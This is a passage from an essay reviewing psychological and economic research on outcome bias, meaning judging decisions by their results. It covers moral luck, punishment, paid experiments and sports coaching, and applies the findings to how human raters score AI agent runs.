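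Other psychologists also think that people reason from the result to the decision maker's state of mind. Kupfer (2026) calls this "backwards inference" in *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement. Kneer and Machery (2019) describe an explanation of moral luck in which a bad result affects the moral judgement only indirectly, because people infer something worse about what the unlucky person thought would happen and so judge that person more harshly. This explanation describes how a result might affect a judgement, but it doesn't show that the inference is sound. A judge who has read a complete record and still infers recklessness from the result has made the same mistake that Fischhoff's students made about the Gurkas.

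### Results as incentives

An employer may reward results without drawing any conclusion about past decisions, because workers who expect the reward may take more care. Suppose nobody can watch a worker, taking care costs the worker effort worth c, and the success rates are again 90% and 70%. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to take care. A bonus of b for success is worth 0.9b − c on average to a careful worker and 0.7b to a careless one, so care pays when

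0.9b − c > 0.7b, or b > 5c.

The bonus has to be more than five times the cost of care because care raises the chance of success by only 20 percentage points. One careful worker in ten will miss the bonus through bad luck, and seven careless workers in ten would collect it. Even an employer who knows this may have no better option, because paying for care directly would require seeing it.

If the employer asks workers how careful they were and what they knew, those who would lose by answering honestly have a reason to lie. If they all claim to have been careful, the employer learns nothing from the claim. Baron and Hershey note that judging by results is especially useful when decision makers want to deceive their evaluators. They add that a general rule of punishing people more for worse consequences might set clearer precedents, even when the court knows what the person knew.

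Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, describe another way to manipulate people who punish. If people punish only when they expect it to change someone's behaviour, others can escape punishment by stubbornly refusing to learn. This tactic doesn't work against people who punish bad results without calculating the benefit.

These arguments concern what to reward or punish, and an employer can withhold a bonus while still recording that the worker decided well. Developers who train an AI system on ratings can't separate the two if one number serves as both the evaluation and the reward. If they can see from a log how carefully an agent worked, they can reward the care itself and avoid penalizing careful agents for bad luck.

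Paying for success can also encourage worse decisions. Suppose a worker can choose between a 90% chance of earning the company $100 and a 60% chance of earning it $200. The second option earns more on average ($120 against $90), but a worker who gets the same bonus for any success will choose the first. Paying in proportion to the earnings could fix this, though a worker who dislikes risk might still choose the safer option.

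Baron (1994) observes in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that some people ignore deterrence when they decide on a punishment, so concern for incentives doesn't explain everyone's decisions. Punishing by results might still have good effects on incentives, even if the people who do it never think about them.

### Blame as a lesson

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposes that people punish accidents because punishment teaches. In The World's *Whether you made right choice or wrong choice* (2015), he discusses two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills someone. The people he surveyed thought the two equally culpable but wanted to punish them differently. Cushman compares this to what happens when a parent's daughter, too young to talk, spills milk on the carpet. She meant no harm, but a parent who doesn't show displeasure misses a chance to teach her. He suggests that the instinct to punish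 accidents may have evolved before people had language.

In *Two Functions of Morality*, Cushman (2013) says that judgements of wrongness depend overwhelmingly on intent, while judgements of deserved punishment also depend on accidental results. On this account, people can punish someone for an accident without thinking that the person acted wrongly. He reports that this pattern appears from an early age, and that it holds in both surveys and games played for money.

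Cushman, Dreber and colleagues used one such game in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009). The first player divides $10 by choosing and rolling one of three dice. One die usually gives everything to the first player, another usually splits the money evenly, and the third usually gives everything to the second player, but any die can produce any of the three results. The second player states in advance how much to add to or subtract from the first player's money, up to $9, for each combination of die and result.

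On average, the 30 second players gave the roller $4.29 less after a selfish result than after a fair one, but only $1.47 less when the roller had chosen the selfish die instead of the fair one. Eleven players responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the choice of die, and none responded only to the choice. The other five gave the maximum reward every time.

Some of this may have been an attempt to even out the money. In a second version of the game, the roller had to use a die that made all three results equally likely, and so had no control. The second players still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result. The other $2.12 of the original $4.29 appeared only when the roller had some control, as one would expect if people punish to teach, since teaching is pointless for someone who cannot affect the result. The two versions showed no such difference after generous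 results. The dissertation *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018) likewise reports that people punished accidents less when the person who caused them had no control over their own behaviour.

Martin and Cushman then tested whether results matter less when people choose a partner than when they punish one. A roller rolled one of two dice to divide $4 with another player. The fair die gave an even split two thirds of the time and everything to the roller otherwise, and the selfish die had the opposite odds. Some players could reward or fine the roller, and others could only decide whether to keep the roller for a second round or switch to someone else. If people punish to change a partner's behavior and switch to avoid a bad partner, results should matter mainly for punishment, because the choice of die better predicts what the roller will do next.

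Of the 31 players who could reward or fine, 14 took the result into account and 14 considered the choice of die. Of the 31 who could stay or switch, 8 took the result into account and 24 considered the choice of die. The difference in how many considered the result is not statistically reliable by itself, but it becomes reliable when one leaves out the players who treated every case alike, or adds the answers of rollers who imagined themselves in the other role. Martin and Cushman call their study "not decisive" on whether teaching is the explanation.

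Martin and Cushman's pilot study gives a further reason for doubt. The players who could reward or fine the roller were going to play a second round, so a lesson might have done some good, but almost none of them rewarded or punished, and they said they feared retaliation. In the main experiment, players who could fine the roller never played again and did not know who the roller was. A roller who had picked the fair die had already made the best possible choice, so a fine could teach nothing useful and might discourage fairness. Martin and Cushman accept this and propose that the urge to punish developed in situations where punishment does teach, but that people also feel it where punishment does not.

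There are alternatives to this evolutionary explanation. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports Nicolas Baumard's objection that costly punishment is very rare in hunter-gatherer societies, and that choosing one's partners is enough to explain human cooperation. Gibson (2026) explains the opposite tendency, blaming people according to what they intended, in evolutionary terms.

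Even where punishment can teach, it may not be needed, since a parent can explain to an older child why the glass should stand away from the edge of the table. In the experiments in *Punishment*, participants expected a penalty that conveyed a message but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that left the offender worse off. They also expected people to learn more when the message was easy to work out. A low score for an unlucky run gives an agent little idea of what to do differently. *Why punishment may work on some, but not all people* (Gilbert, 2021) describes an experimental video game which suggested that some people keep making choices that get them punished because they don't see how those choices lead to punishment.

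People may also overestimate how much blame improves performance. The psychologist Kahneman, in *Quotation*, recalls advising flight instructors to praise good performance. One objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised them and better after he screamed at them for a bad manoeuvre. Kahneman recognised that chance alone would produce this pattern. If a cadet flies a manoeuvre well 80% of the time regardless of what anyone says, a good attempt will follow four in five bad ones, so an instructor who screams after every bad attempt will usually see an improvement.

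The larger problem is that the aim of teaching people would justify fining them for a bad result, but not thinking less of their decision. On Cushman's account, accidental results should matter little when people judge wrongness or choose partners. Yet Baron and Hershey's students, who had nobody to teach, predicted less competence after bad results when they imagined patients using the predictions to choose a physician. The difference may be that a roller's choice of die reveals their intentions almost perfectly, while a single decision reveals much less about a physician's competence.

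### Correcting wrong beliefs about the odds

People who make or judge decisions can also learn the odds from results. Suppose the documentation for the customer database puts the chance of a collision at 1%, and the company then records 4 collisions in 50 runs. If the true chance were 1%, fewer than one in 500 sets of 50 runs would have four or more collisions, so the company should stop trusting the documentation. An agent that knows about the collisions and still issues the command without a copy makes a worse decision than the earlier agents, which had only the documentation. The collisions do not make the earlier decisions worse, and as Baron and Hershey point out, they are useful only because similar decisions will follow.

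Learning from other people's results can mislead. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a coach who cannot see whether a player is injured. An injury affects both whether the player shoots and whether the shot succeeds. Suppose healthy players score with 30% of their shots and injured ones with 10%, and healthy players take 90% of all shots. The coach sees 28% of shots go in. If passing leads to a goal 20% of the time for everyone, the coach will conclude that players should always shoot, even though injured players would do better to pass. Players know whether they are injured, so they can avoid this mistake when they learn from their own results.

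Schulte and Poupart also distinguish two questions a player might ask after passing. The player can answer the first, "What if I had taken a shot?", from the success rates of past shots. The second is "I failed to score. What if I had taken a shot?" Past success rates are not enough to answer it, even for a player learning from experience, because the failure is a clue to the conditions at that moment. For instance, the goalkeeper may have been unusually alert, which would also have made a shot less likely to succeed. The player therefore needs a model of what causes what, and so do judges who ask whether another choice would have prevented a particular failure.

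### When none of these reasons applies

People count results even when they have no such reason to, as in Baron and Hershey's gambling stories. Effort could not affect the roulette wheel, and nobody had the odds wrong. The gambler was imaginary, so a low rating could not motivate or teach him. The students still rated winners' choices higher than losers'. In the card-deck experiment, people came to trust winners more even when the losers had made better decisions.

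One possible defence of these ratings is that the participants did not believe they had been given all the facts. Baron and Hershey allow for this but still consider the judgement biased if the participants had no good reason for their doubts. A better defence is that judging by results is a sensible habit, and people cannot be expected to drop it for an unusual case in a laboratory. Baron and Hershey agree that the habit is usually fairly harmless, and worry mainly about cases where much depends on the verdict, such as malpractice suits and elections. Under this defence, the habit may be worth having, but the ratings are still wrong in the particular case.

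Researchers can distinguish sound inference from bias outside the laboratory by comparing a rater's judgments with Bayes' rule, as Peecher and Piercey did. Before learning the result, the rater should estimate how common careful agents are and how often careful and careless agents succeed, because hindsight bias could distort later estimates. Researchers can also vary how much the log contains. A rater who uses results only as evidence will give them less weight as the log becomes more complete, and none once it fully shows how the agent decided. If ratings still differ by result at that point, inference cannot justify the difference. To study the other two reasons for counting the result, incentives and learning, researchers could vary whether the rating will affect the agent's pay or its later behaviour. Raters who count the result equally in every condition are not responding to those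 reasons.

Researchers can also test whether the ratings predict what happens next. Among the 200 agents, those that succeeded once have an 81% chance of succeeding at a similar job, and those that failed have a 75% chance. Raters who expect a much larger difference are giving the first result too much weight. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 700 agents that had succeeded and as many that had failed.

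## How the question and the setting change the size of the effect

The size of outcome bias varies widely between experiments. In the 2023 replication, participants rated the decision to operate 1.1 points lower on a seven-point scale when the operation had failed. But in *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery showed people a good and a bad ending side by side, and almost nine in ten rated the two acts as equally wrong. The size of the bias depends on which question people answer, whether they see one ending or both, and what they know about the odds. No single correction will therefore fit every rating form, but a better form can make the bias smaller.

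### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that results affect judgements of wrongness less than they affect judgements of punishment. Judgements of blame were like those of punishment, in that they depended on both the person's state of mind and whether the person had caused harm.

Kneer and Machery tested this with a story about a mother, Anna, who is running a bath. She tells her two-year-old son to stand by the tub, leaves for five minutes to answer the phone, and returns to find he has drowned. In the other version, the mother, now called Beth, finds her son standing where she left him. One group of 196 people read one version each, and another group of 95 read both and rated both mothers. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a toymaker who doesn't test a new supplier's paint for lead, although the supplier has had lead problems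 before. In that experiment, 254 people read one version and 320 read both.

The table gives Cohen's d for the effect of the result and the share of people who gave the lucky and the unlucky agent the same rating when they read both versions.

| Question | Bath, one version each (d) | Bath, both versions (d) | Bath, same rating | Toymaker, one version each (d) | Toymaker, same rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
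| How wrong was it? | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
| How blameworthy is the agent? | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
| How permissible was it? | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 0.06 | 90% |
| How much punishment is deserved? | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

Among people who read only one version, the result affected ratings of punishment two to three times as strongly as ratings of wrongness. The confidence intervals for the two effects overlap in the bath experiment, but in the larger toymaker experiment the effect on punishment was clearly larger.

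In Cushman's experiments, ratings of blame depended on results much as ratings of punishment did, but in Kneer and Machery's they followed the same pattern as ratings of wrongness. Cushman suggested to Kneer and Machery that the wording might be responsible, because he had asked about "blame" and they had asked whether the agent was "blameworthy". They mention unpublished work by other researchers that also suggests this. If this is right, changing one word on a rating form can change how much the result affects the rating.

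Participants in the 2023 replication rated how good the decision was, which none of these four questions covered. The effect there was at least d = 0.77, far above the values for wrongness here, though the stories and procedures differed. Asking about the decision instead of the punishment does not remove the effect.

### One ending or both

The bias shrinks when people see both endings. In the bath story, this isn't due to how d was calculated. The reported d for wrongness is 0.16, but dividing by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings would have given 0.29.

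Rating both versions of a case probably isn't enough by itself to remove outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students also rated both, but the matching cases were far apart in the questionnaire, and the students gave equal ratings in only 46% of comparisons. People may need to see that only the result has changed.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, repeated the side-by-side comparison with two more stories, one about a farmer who skipped flood protection and one about a driver who sped through a crossing. Most participants (86%) assigned the driver equal blame whether or not he hit another car, and a smaller majority, still above 60%, did the same for the farmer. Only about half assigned equal punishment in each story.

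Kneer and Machery's punishment ratings count against the idea that people who see both versions give equal ratings only to look consistent. The same people answered all four questions, and a wish to look consistent should have affected every answer. Yet 36% of those who read both bath stories, and 45% of those who read both toymaker stories, gave the two agents different punishments, so they were willing to treat the agents differently where they thought the result mattered.

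Kneer and Machery also questioned 121 people who had not rated any stories and so had no earlier answers to match. The researchers asked them about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, one of whom causes a very bad result by chance. About three quarters agreed that the two deserve the same judgement of wrongness, blame and permissibility. Just over half agreed that they deserve the same punishment.

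These replies do not fully answer the objection. People may also want to look principled, and they may sincerely hold a principle on reflection that does not guide them when they judge a single case. This matters a great deal for a theory of what people believe about luck, but less for someone collecting ratings, because two runs with the same decision should get the same score, and equal scores are useful whatever the rater's motive. But the same raters may not stay unbiased when they go back to judging one run at a time. Equal scores can also both be wrong, for example when a rater is too generous to a careless agent both times.

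People often depart from their principles when they judge single cases. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes research by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues, who found that most people reject moral luck in principle but still apply it in practice. This seems to conflict with the 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues, where only 6% said that one should not take the outcome into account. The wording probably explains much of the disagreement. The replication asked whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, and outcomes are often informative, whereas Kneer and Machery specified that the two people differed only by chance. Some of the other 94% might well agree that pure luck should not count, in which case their ratings fit their principles less well than they appeared to.

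Comparing two people side by side can expose luck only if luck is the only difference between them. In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), participants evaluated someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both people together. These two people differ in both intention and result, so anyone comparing them has to decide which matters more. The results may be easier to compare, in which case a side-by-side format could draw more attention to them instead of less.

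### How much of the effect runs through judged probability

People who see only one ending have to estimate for themselves how likely it was, and hindsight bias can affect that estimate. In a further experiment with the bath story, Kneer and Machery had 566 people each read one version and asked them how probable an accident had been. Those who read about the drowning put the probability at 59% on average, and the others put it at 47%. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, but both groups gave similar answers about what she actually knew and believed. This is evidence against the explanation that people judge an unlucky person harshly because they infer something worse about what that person was thinking.

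Kneer and Skoczeń examined the same chain of judgements with the farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she expects no flood and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden storm floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Each of 169 people read one version. Those who read about the flood agreed less that she had good reasons to expect a dry year (d = 0.78). They also rated her as more negligent (0.61), more blameworthy (0.70) and deserving of more punishment (1.18).

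Kneer and Skoczeń argue against defending these answers on the grounds that a flood is evidence that floods were likely. They say people do not accept this reasoning when they can see how it would affect their answers. Of the participants who read both versions, 79% gave estimates of the flood's objective probability that were within five percentage points of each other.

In a statistical analysis, judgements about the farmer's reasons and negligence accounted for nearly all of the flood's effect on blame. Judgements about probability and negligence accounted for about a third of its effect on punishment. The analysis can't establish what caused what, since people who already blame the farmer may think less of her reasons as a result.

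A better test is to fix the probability and measure how much of the effect remains. The researchers told another group that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. People who read the two versions then gave almost the same probability judgements, and the effect fell from 0.70 to 0.38 for blame and from 1.18 to 0.63 for punishment. In the story about the driver, an expert's estimate reduced both effects by only about a quarter. Going by these experiments, judged probability accounts for between a quarter and a half of the effect, much less than the statistical analysis suggested for blame. The true share could be somewhat higher, because more than half of the people who read the expert's flood estimate still gave a probability above 5%.

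This fits Baron and Hershey's finding that the outcome changes ratings even when people know the odds.

### Good and bad decisions about a dam

Most of these experiments hold the decision constant and vary only the result. Comparing the influence of the two requires varying both, as Mowen did in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, using a story about a dam on the Platte River.

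Participants imagined living below the dam during heavy rain. In the second of his two studies, releasing water early would certainly flood 300 homes. Holding the water would flood none if the rain stopped and 600 if it continued. Holding was therefore the better choice when the chance of continued rain was 1 in 3, which meant 200 flooded homes on average, and the worse choice when the chance was 2 in 3, which meant 400. The manager always held the water, and participants knew everything he knew.

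Among 109 adults, most of them from local clubs and church groups, the result explained 25.2% of the variation in rated decision quality. Mowen reports that the odds explained 1.2%, but his own test statistics imply nearly 4%. The gap is large either way, though it depends on how much he varied each factor. The odds went from one third to two thirds, while the result went from no flooding to the loss of the participant's own home. A study with longer odds and a smaller flood might find a different gap.

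Participants had noticed the odds. When Mowen asked what they would have done themselves, they were less inclined to hold the water if rain was likely. In the first study, with 85 business students, the odds also affected what the students said they would do, but had no reliable effect on how they rated the manager's decision or his competence.

How much control someone had over events also matters, as the dice games of Cushman and colleagues showed. People forgive actions that the person couldn't control. Martin and Cushman (2016) doubt that this happens because people stop seeing the person as the cause of the harm, since people readily describe inanimate things as causes even though those things have no control over what they do.

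### Near misses

Mowen's second study also shows that bad decisions are most likely to go unnoticed when they turn out well. After a flood, participants rated holding the water as a worse decision if rain had been likely than if it had been unlikely. When the rain stopped, they rated the good and the bad decision about equally.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found the same for near misses, events that come close to disaster but end well by chance. Their participants, who included NASA staff, evaluated a space mission manager who had skipped some checks under time pressure. In one version, a design flaw caused trouble after launch, and only the position of the sun saved the mission. Participants rated this manager about as highly as one whose mission had no trouble, and well above one whose spacecraft was lost, even though the near miss was evidence of danger.

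People also judge their own decisions by their results, and may then repeat those decisions. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons cite work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) in which these judgments affected whether people evacuated before a hurricane.

### Decisions that cost something

People can credit a decision for a success it did not contribute to. Lewis and Simmons asked 403 people to imagine a raffle with 100 numbers and a $200 gift card as the prize. In the scenario, they had bought ten extra numbers for $10, which raised their chance of winning by ten percentage points. Some had started with 60 numbers and won, while others had started with 30 and lost. The extra numbers did not change the result in either version, but the winners rated the purchase at 4.59 out of 7 and the losers rated it at 3.18.

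Lewis and Simmons think outcome bias is stronger when a decision has a cost, because someone who has paid for raffle numbers looks for a justification and a win seems to provide one. A person who declined to buy them doesn't need one, having saved $10 whatever the result.

If people expect to feel this way afterwards, that should affect their choices. In a second experiment, 158 participants could improve their chances of winning small prizes by typing "ab" many times. For a $5 gift card, 110 repetitions raised the chance from 3% to 15% for some and from 85% to 97% for others. The improvement was equally large, but the odds of agreeing to do the work were about 3.5 times as high when participants were already likely to win.

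### Ethically doubtful acts

In *No Harm, No Foul* (2009), Gino, Moore and Bazerman describe two studies in which people judged ethically questionable behaviour after learning its result. According to Kneer and Machery, the result changed ratings of how unethical the behaviour was as much as it changed blame and punishment. That would contradict Cushman's finding that judgements of wrongness depend little on results.

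One possible reason for such disagreements is that most researchers vary only what a person intended and what happened, and leave out negligence (Nobes, 2023). In a story about a careless person, readers can use the result to judge how careless that person was. They can do this less in a story about someone who plainly meant harm.

In 2023 other researchers accused Francesca Gino, an author of both *No Harm, No Foul* and *Overcoming the outcome bias*, of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. On its page for the second paper, *Overcoming The Outcome Bias*, Many Co-Authors asks the co-authors to state whether she was involved in collecting the data for each study. Neither paper should carry much weight until independent researchers have repeated the experiments.

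### Which remedies work

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies on both of their stories. Some participants estimated the odds before learning the result. Others read two possible endings and then learned which one had happened. A third group read an expert's estimate of the odds. The table gives Cohen's d for the effect that remained.

| Remedy | Blame, flood | Punishment, flood | Blame, driver | Punishment, driver |
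|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the odds first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | not significant | 0.91 |
| Read an expert's estimate | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |

Reading both endings reduced the effect for the flood story more than it appears from the table. That experiment had its own comparison group, in which d was 0.94 for blame and 1.22 for punishment. Relative to that group, reading both endings cut the effect on blame by half and the effect on punishment by almost two thirds. With the two stories combined, reading both endings and reading an expert's estimate each reliably reduced both effects.

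Estimating the odds first worked less well. It reliably reduced the effect on punishment but not on blame, and in the driver story the effect on blame was larger with the remedy than without it. People apparently revise their view of the odds once they know the result, even if they have just written down an estimate. These participants recorded only the odds beforehand. If raters instead record a final rating of the decision itself before they learn the result, the result can't influence that rating.

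Warnings about hindsight bias have not worked well. Pohl and Hell (1996), cited by Kneer and Skoczeń, tried to reduce the bias by explaining it to participants, but failed. Vohs (2012) notes in *Hindsight bias* that the bias is hard to explain to experienced decision makers because they can mistake it for learning from experience.

Asking people to answer as if they did not know the result also does little good. When Fischhoff and later Chen and colleagues tried this, the result still affected the answers.

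Drawing attention to the decision maker's intentions looks more promising. Aiyer and colleagues report that Sezer and colleagues found less outcome bias when people had those intentions clearly in mind before giving their evaluation. Kneer and Machery report a similar result from *No Harm, No Foul*, where people primed to think slowly and analytically were less affected by results than people primed to rely on intuition. Both findings come from the papers that most need independent replication.

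The evidence for reading both endings and for expert estimates is stronger, because Kneer and Skoczeń registered their main experiments in advance and repeated them with a second story. But they ran both sets of experiments themselves, with online participants in the United States, and measured blame and punishment, not decision quality. Any estimate of how well these remedies would work on ratings of decisions is therefore an extrapolation.

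### What to tell raters

A rating form should ask about the decision and the damage in separate questions. If it asks for only one overall score, a rater who is upset about lost customer records can express that only through the score. The form should also avoid suggesting that a low score is a penalty. In these experiments, results affected judgements of punishment more than any other judgement, and a rater who knows that the score will train the agent may be thinking about what the agent deserves.

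If someone knows the odds, the rating form should state them. A company that has recorded 4 collisions in 50 runs can print that figure next to the log of a run that destroyed records. The figure has to come from data on past runs or from someone who has not seen how this run ended, or hindsight bias will affect the estimate. Kneer and Skoczeń add that courts should choose experts carefully because their estimates are so influential. A wrong figure on a form would likewise mislead every rater who read it.

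If nobody knows the odds, the form can describe the outcome that didn't happen. For the run that destroyed records, this means noting that the same command could have gone through without a collision. A note is at least as important for the run that ended well, where the command could have destroyed a batch of records. Mowen's participants noticed the bad decision only when the homes flooded, so raters probably need more help with successes than with failures.

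To use the format that worked for Kneer and Machery, developers would need to show raters two runs that are identical up to the chance event. If no such pair exists, they could write the second ending themselves. Developers commonly show raters two answers to the same request side by side, but doing this with two ordinary runs is not an equivalent remedy. The runs differ in the quality of the work as well as in luck, and raters can't easily tell which difference produced the better ending.

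Just telling raters to ignore the result is unlikely to reduce outcome bias much. It would also be a mistake when raters see only part of the agent's log, because the result is still evidence of how carefully the agent worked.

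## Whether money, expertise and responsibility remove the effect

Someone who rates an imaginary operation loses nothing by misjudging it. People whose money or jobs depend on judging well have more reason to be careful. Researchers have looked for outcome bias among such people in paid experiments, where a die or a computer generates the random element, and in professional sport, where thousands of matches are decided by a few centimetres or a single point.

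### Paying to punish a worker

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, paired students at two American universities, one in effect as an employer and the other as a worker. The employer had $7 and won another $6 if a six-sided die landed on a winning number. The employer started with one winning number, and the worker, who had $13, could buy the employer up to four more at 50 cents each. The employer always saw how many the worker had bought. The employer could then take up to $4 from the worker's earnings, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken. Partners changed every round, and one of the 13 rounds, picked at random, determined everyone's pay.

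The number of purchases fully describes the worker's effort, so the employer learns nothing more about it from the roll. Yet when workers had bought equally many numbers, employers who saw the roll first took 67 cents less after a win than after a loss. Each number bought reduced the deduction by 36 cents, so a win reduced it as much as buying 1.9 extra numbers.

Other employers chose the deduction before learning the result, and they took 57 cents less for each number bought. The difference between this and the 36 cents for employers who saw the roll first is only marginally reliable (p = 0.08), but if it is real, it could change whether a selfish worker should buy an extra number. An extra number costs 50 cents. It saves the worker 57 cents if the employer can't see the roll, but only 47 cents if the employer can (36 cents directly and 11 cents from raising the chance of a win by one sixth).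 The workers did not know which kind of employer they had, so the experiment did not test whether they would buy fewer numbers knowing that the employer would see the roll.

Deductions changed how many numbers workers bought next. Taking a dollar from a worker who had bought fewer than four numbers raised that worker's next purchase by 0.12 numbers. Taking a dollar from one who had bought all four lowered the next purchase by 0.19, so punishing the most generous workers for bad luck was counterproductive.

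Employers who lost may have been disappointed or wanted to even out the earnings. Brownback and Kuhn therefore recruited 99 people online who had no stake in the roll and always had less money than either player. These outsiders paid 10 cents for each dollar they took from a worker. They took 28 cents less after a win and 20 cents less for each number the worker bought, so a win reduced the amount taken by as much as buying 1.4 extra numbers. Brownback and Kuhn compare luck with the standard deviation of effort and describe the outsiders as just as biased as the employers.

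Luck still affected people's guesses when they were paid for accuracy. Another 100 people saw what a worker had bought in one round and how the die landed, then guessed the worker's average purchase over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the truth earned $1 on top of a fixed $2.50. A win raised the guesses by 0.16, about a third of the 0.46 increase for each number bought.

Brownback and Kuhn conclude that the bias arises because people believe the lucky generally work harder. That belief is probably only part of the explanation. In their model, evaluators punish workers according to how much effort they believe those workers usually make. If so, a lucky roll should have the same effect as an equal number of purchases in both the deductions and the guesses, but in the outsiders' deductions it had the effect of about four times as many purchases as in the guesses.

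Employers made little effort to protect themselves from the bias. In another version of the game, they could choose whether to see the roll before deciding on the deduction. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. Workers seemed to understand the problem better. When they controlled what the employer saw, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. Showing a win rather than hiding it reduced the deduction by 44 cents.

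### Bonuses for investment agents

Experimenters at Tilburg University studied bonuses instead of punishments. In each of 67 pairs of students, one owned 100 points and the other, the agent, decided how many to put into a risky investment. The investment had a one-in-three chance of returning three and a half times the stake, and otherwise the whole stake was lost. The owner knew these odds, saw how much the agent had risked, and could pay a bonus of up to 100 points from a separate fund. Each point was worth one cent. The pairs stayed together for five rounds, so owners could use the bonus to encourage the amount of risk they wanted.

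| When the owner set the bonus | Average bonus if the investment succeeded | Average bonus if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the result | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| After learning the result | 28.8 | 10.5 |

The first row includes the baseline that the 2023 replication lacked, owners who did not know the result. Compared with them, owners who knew it paid about 10 points more after a success and 8 less after a failure. The sizes of these two shifts do not differ statistically reliably, so success and failure seem to have mattered about equally.

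In a related online experiment, 297 people imagined that an adviser had invested their money. Those who learned the result rated the decision and the result in separate questions. The result still changed their ratings of the decision, and success raised those ratings more than failure lowered them. Separate questions on a rating form may therefore reduce the bias, but they don't remove it.

In a further experiment in Heidelberg, the owners first told their advisers how much risk to take, so they had to decide what they wanted before they saw the result. Afterwards they sent a message saying how satisfied they were with the decision. Owners whose advisers had ignored the request and been lucky were more satisfied on average (1.1, where zero is neutral) than those whose advisers had followed it and been unlucky (0.6).

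A model by the economist Loewenfeld predicts that such rewards could lead an agent to make worse choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two bets on one roll of a die. The first pays the number rolled, in dollars. The second pays $7 on a one, and otherwise a dollar less than the number rolled. The second bet is better because its six equally likely payouts are $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $7, while the first bet's are $1 to $6. But the first bet pays a dollar more on five rolls out of six, so an employer who rewards whichever choice turned out better will usually reward the worse bet.

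### Narrow wins and losses in basketball

Outside the laboratory, where researchers can't assign luck with a die, they can compare nearly equal performances that narrowly succeeded or failed. The economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price did this with more than 20,000 NBA basketball games. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. BYU's *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, a summary from the economists' university, reports that coaches made changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. That relative difference is larger than 17%, so the two sources probably cover different ranges of scores.

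A coach who changes the line-up after a heavy defeat may be learning from it. A coach can learn little from a one-point defeat, because teams that lost by one point had nearly the same records over the previous five games and the next five as teams that won by one point. The researchers also looked at free throws, which are unopposed shots awarded after a foul. A coach can't control how accurately the other team takes them. In one 2010 game, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 free throws, their opponents made 22 of 24, and Detroit lost by six points.

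If opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. This effect is small, but it comes from a small amount of luck. A team takes about 25 free throws a game, so the difference is worth only 2.5 points, which often won't change who wins.

Price and his colleagues found no consistency from game to game in how inaccurately a team's opponents shot free throws. Opponents' accuracy could partly reflect coaching if some coaches had their players foul poor shooters, but a coach with this skill would face inaccurate opponents game after game. Betting markets could hardly predict free-throw luck either.

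These tests make it unlikely that coaches were drawing a sound inference from the result. They don't prove that coaches thought worse of their line-ups, since a coach who fears dismissal may change the team after a defeat just to be seen doing something. If so, the coach might be responding sensibly to the club's outcome bias. But the researchers estimate that the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season, which would be a large sacrifice just to keep up appearances.

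### A model of the biased coach

In an earlier study of American football, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, set out what a biased coach does differently. The coach has two game plans and uses Bayes' rule to judge which is better. The final margin contains all the evidence there is, but a biased coach counts the win or loss as further evidence. Leaving out their allowance for changing conditions, the coach's odds that the current plan is the better one become

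after a win: odds before × evidence from the margin × k

after a loss: odds before × evidence from the margin ÷ k,

where k is 1 for an unbiased coach and larger for a biased one.

Suppose a coach is 55% sure of the current plan (odds of 1.22 to 1), and a one-point win or loss is no evidence about the plan. An unbiased coach stays at 55%. If k is 1.5, a biased coach moves to 65% after a one-point win and 45% after a one-point loss, and so changes plan only after the loss. After a big win or a big loss, the margin is usually strong enough evidence that both coaches make the same choice.

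The researchers tested the model on 5,661 games over 25 seasons, measuring how often each team passed the ball instead of running with it. Teams stuck to their previous balance of passing and running more closely after narrow wins than after narrow losses. Coaches also reacted as much to successes they should have expected as to surprising ones, although an expected success gives them no new information. The later basketball study, also titled *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches changed strategy even after expected losses.

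In the football games, coaches also changed their attack when it was the defence that had failed. This is weaker evidence of bias than the basketball free throws, because a team that has found a weakness in its defence may have a good reason to attack differently.

People make the same mistake with their own investments. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst (2005) in which most students chose the option with the clearly higher average return. When that choice turned out badly, 23% then switched to the worse option, compared with 2% when it turned out well.

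### Shots off the post and penalty shoot-outs

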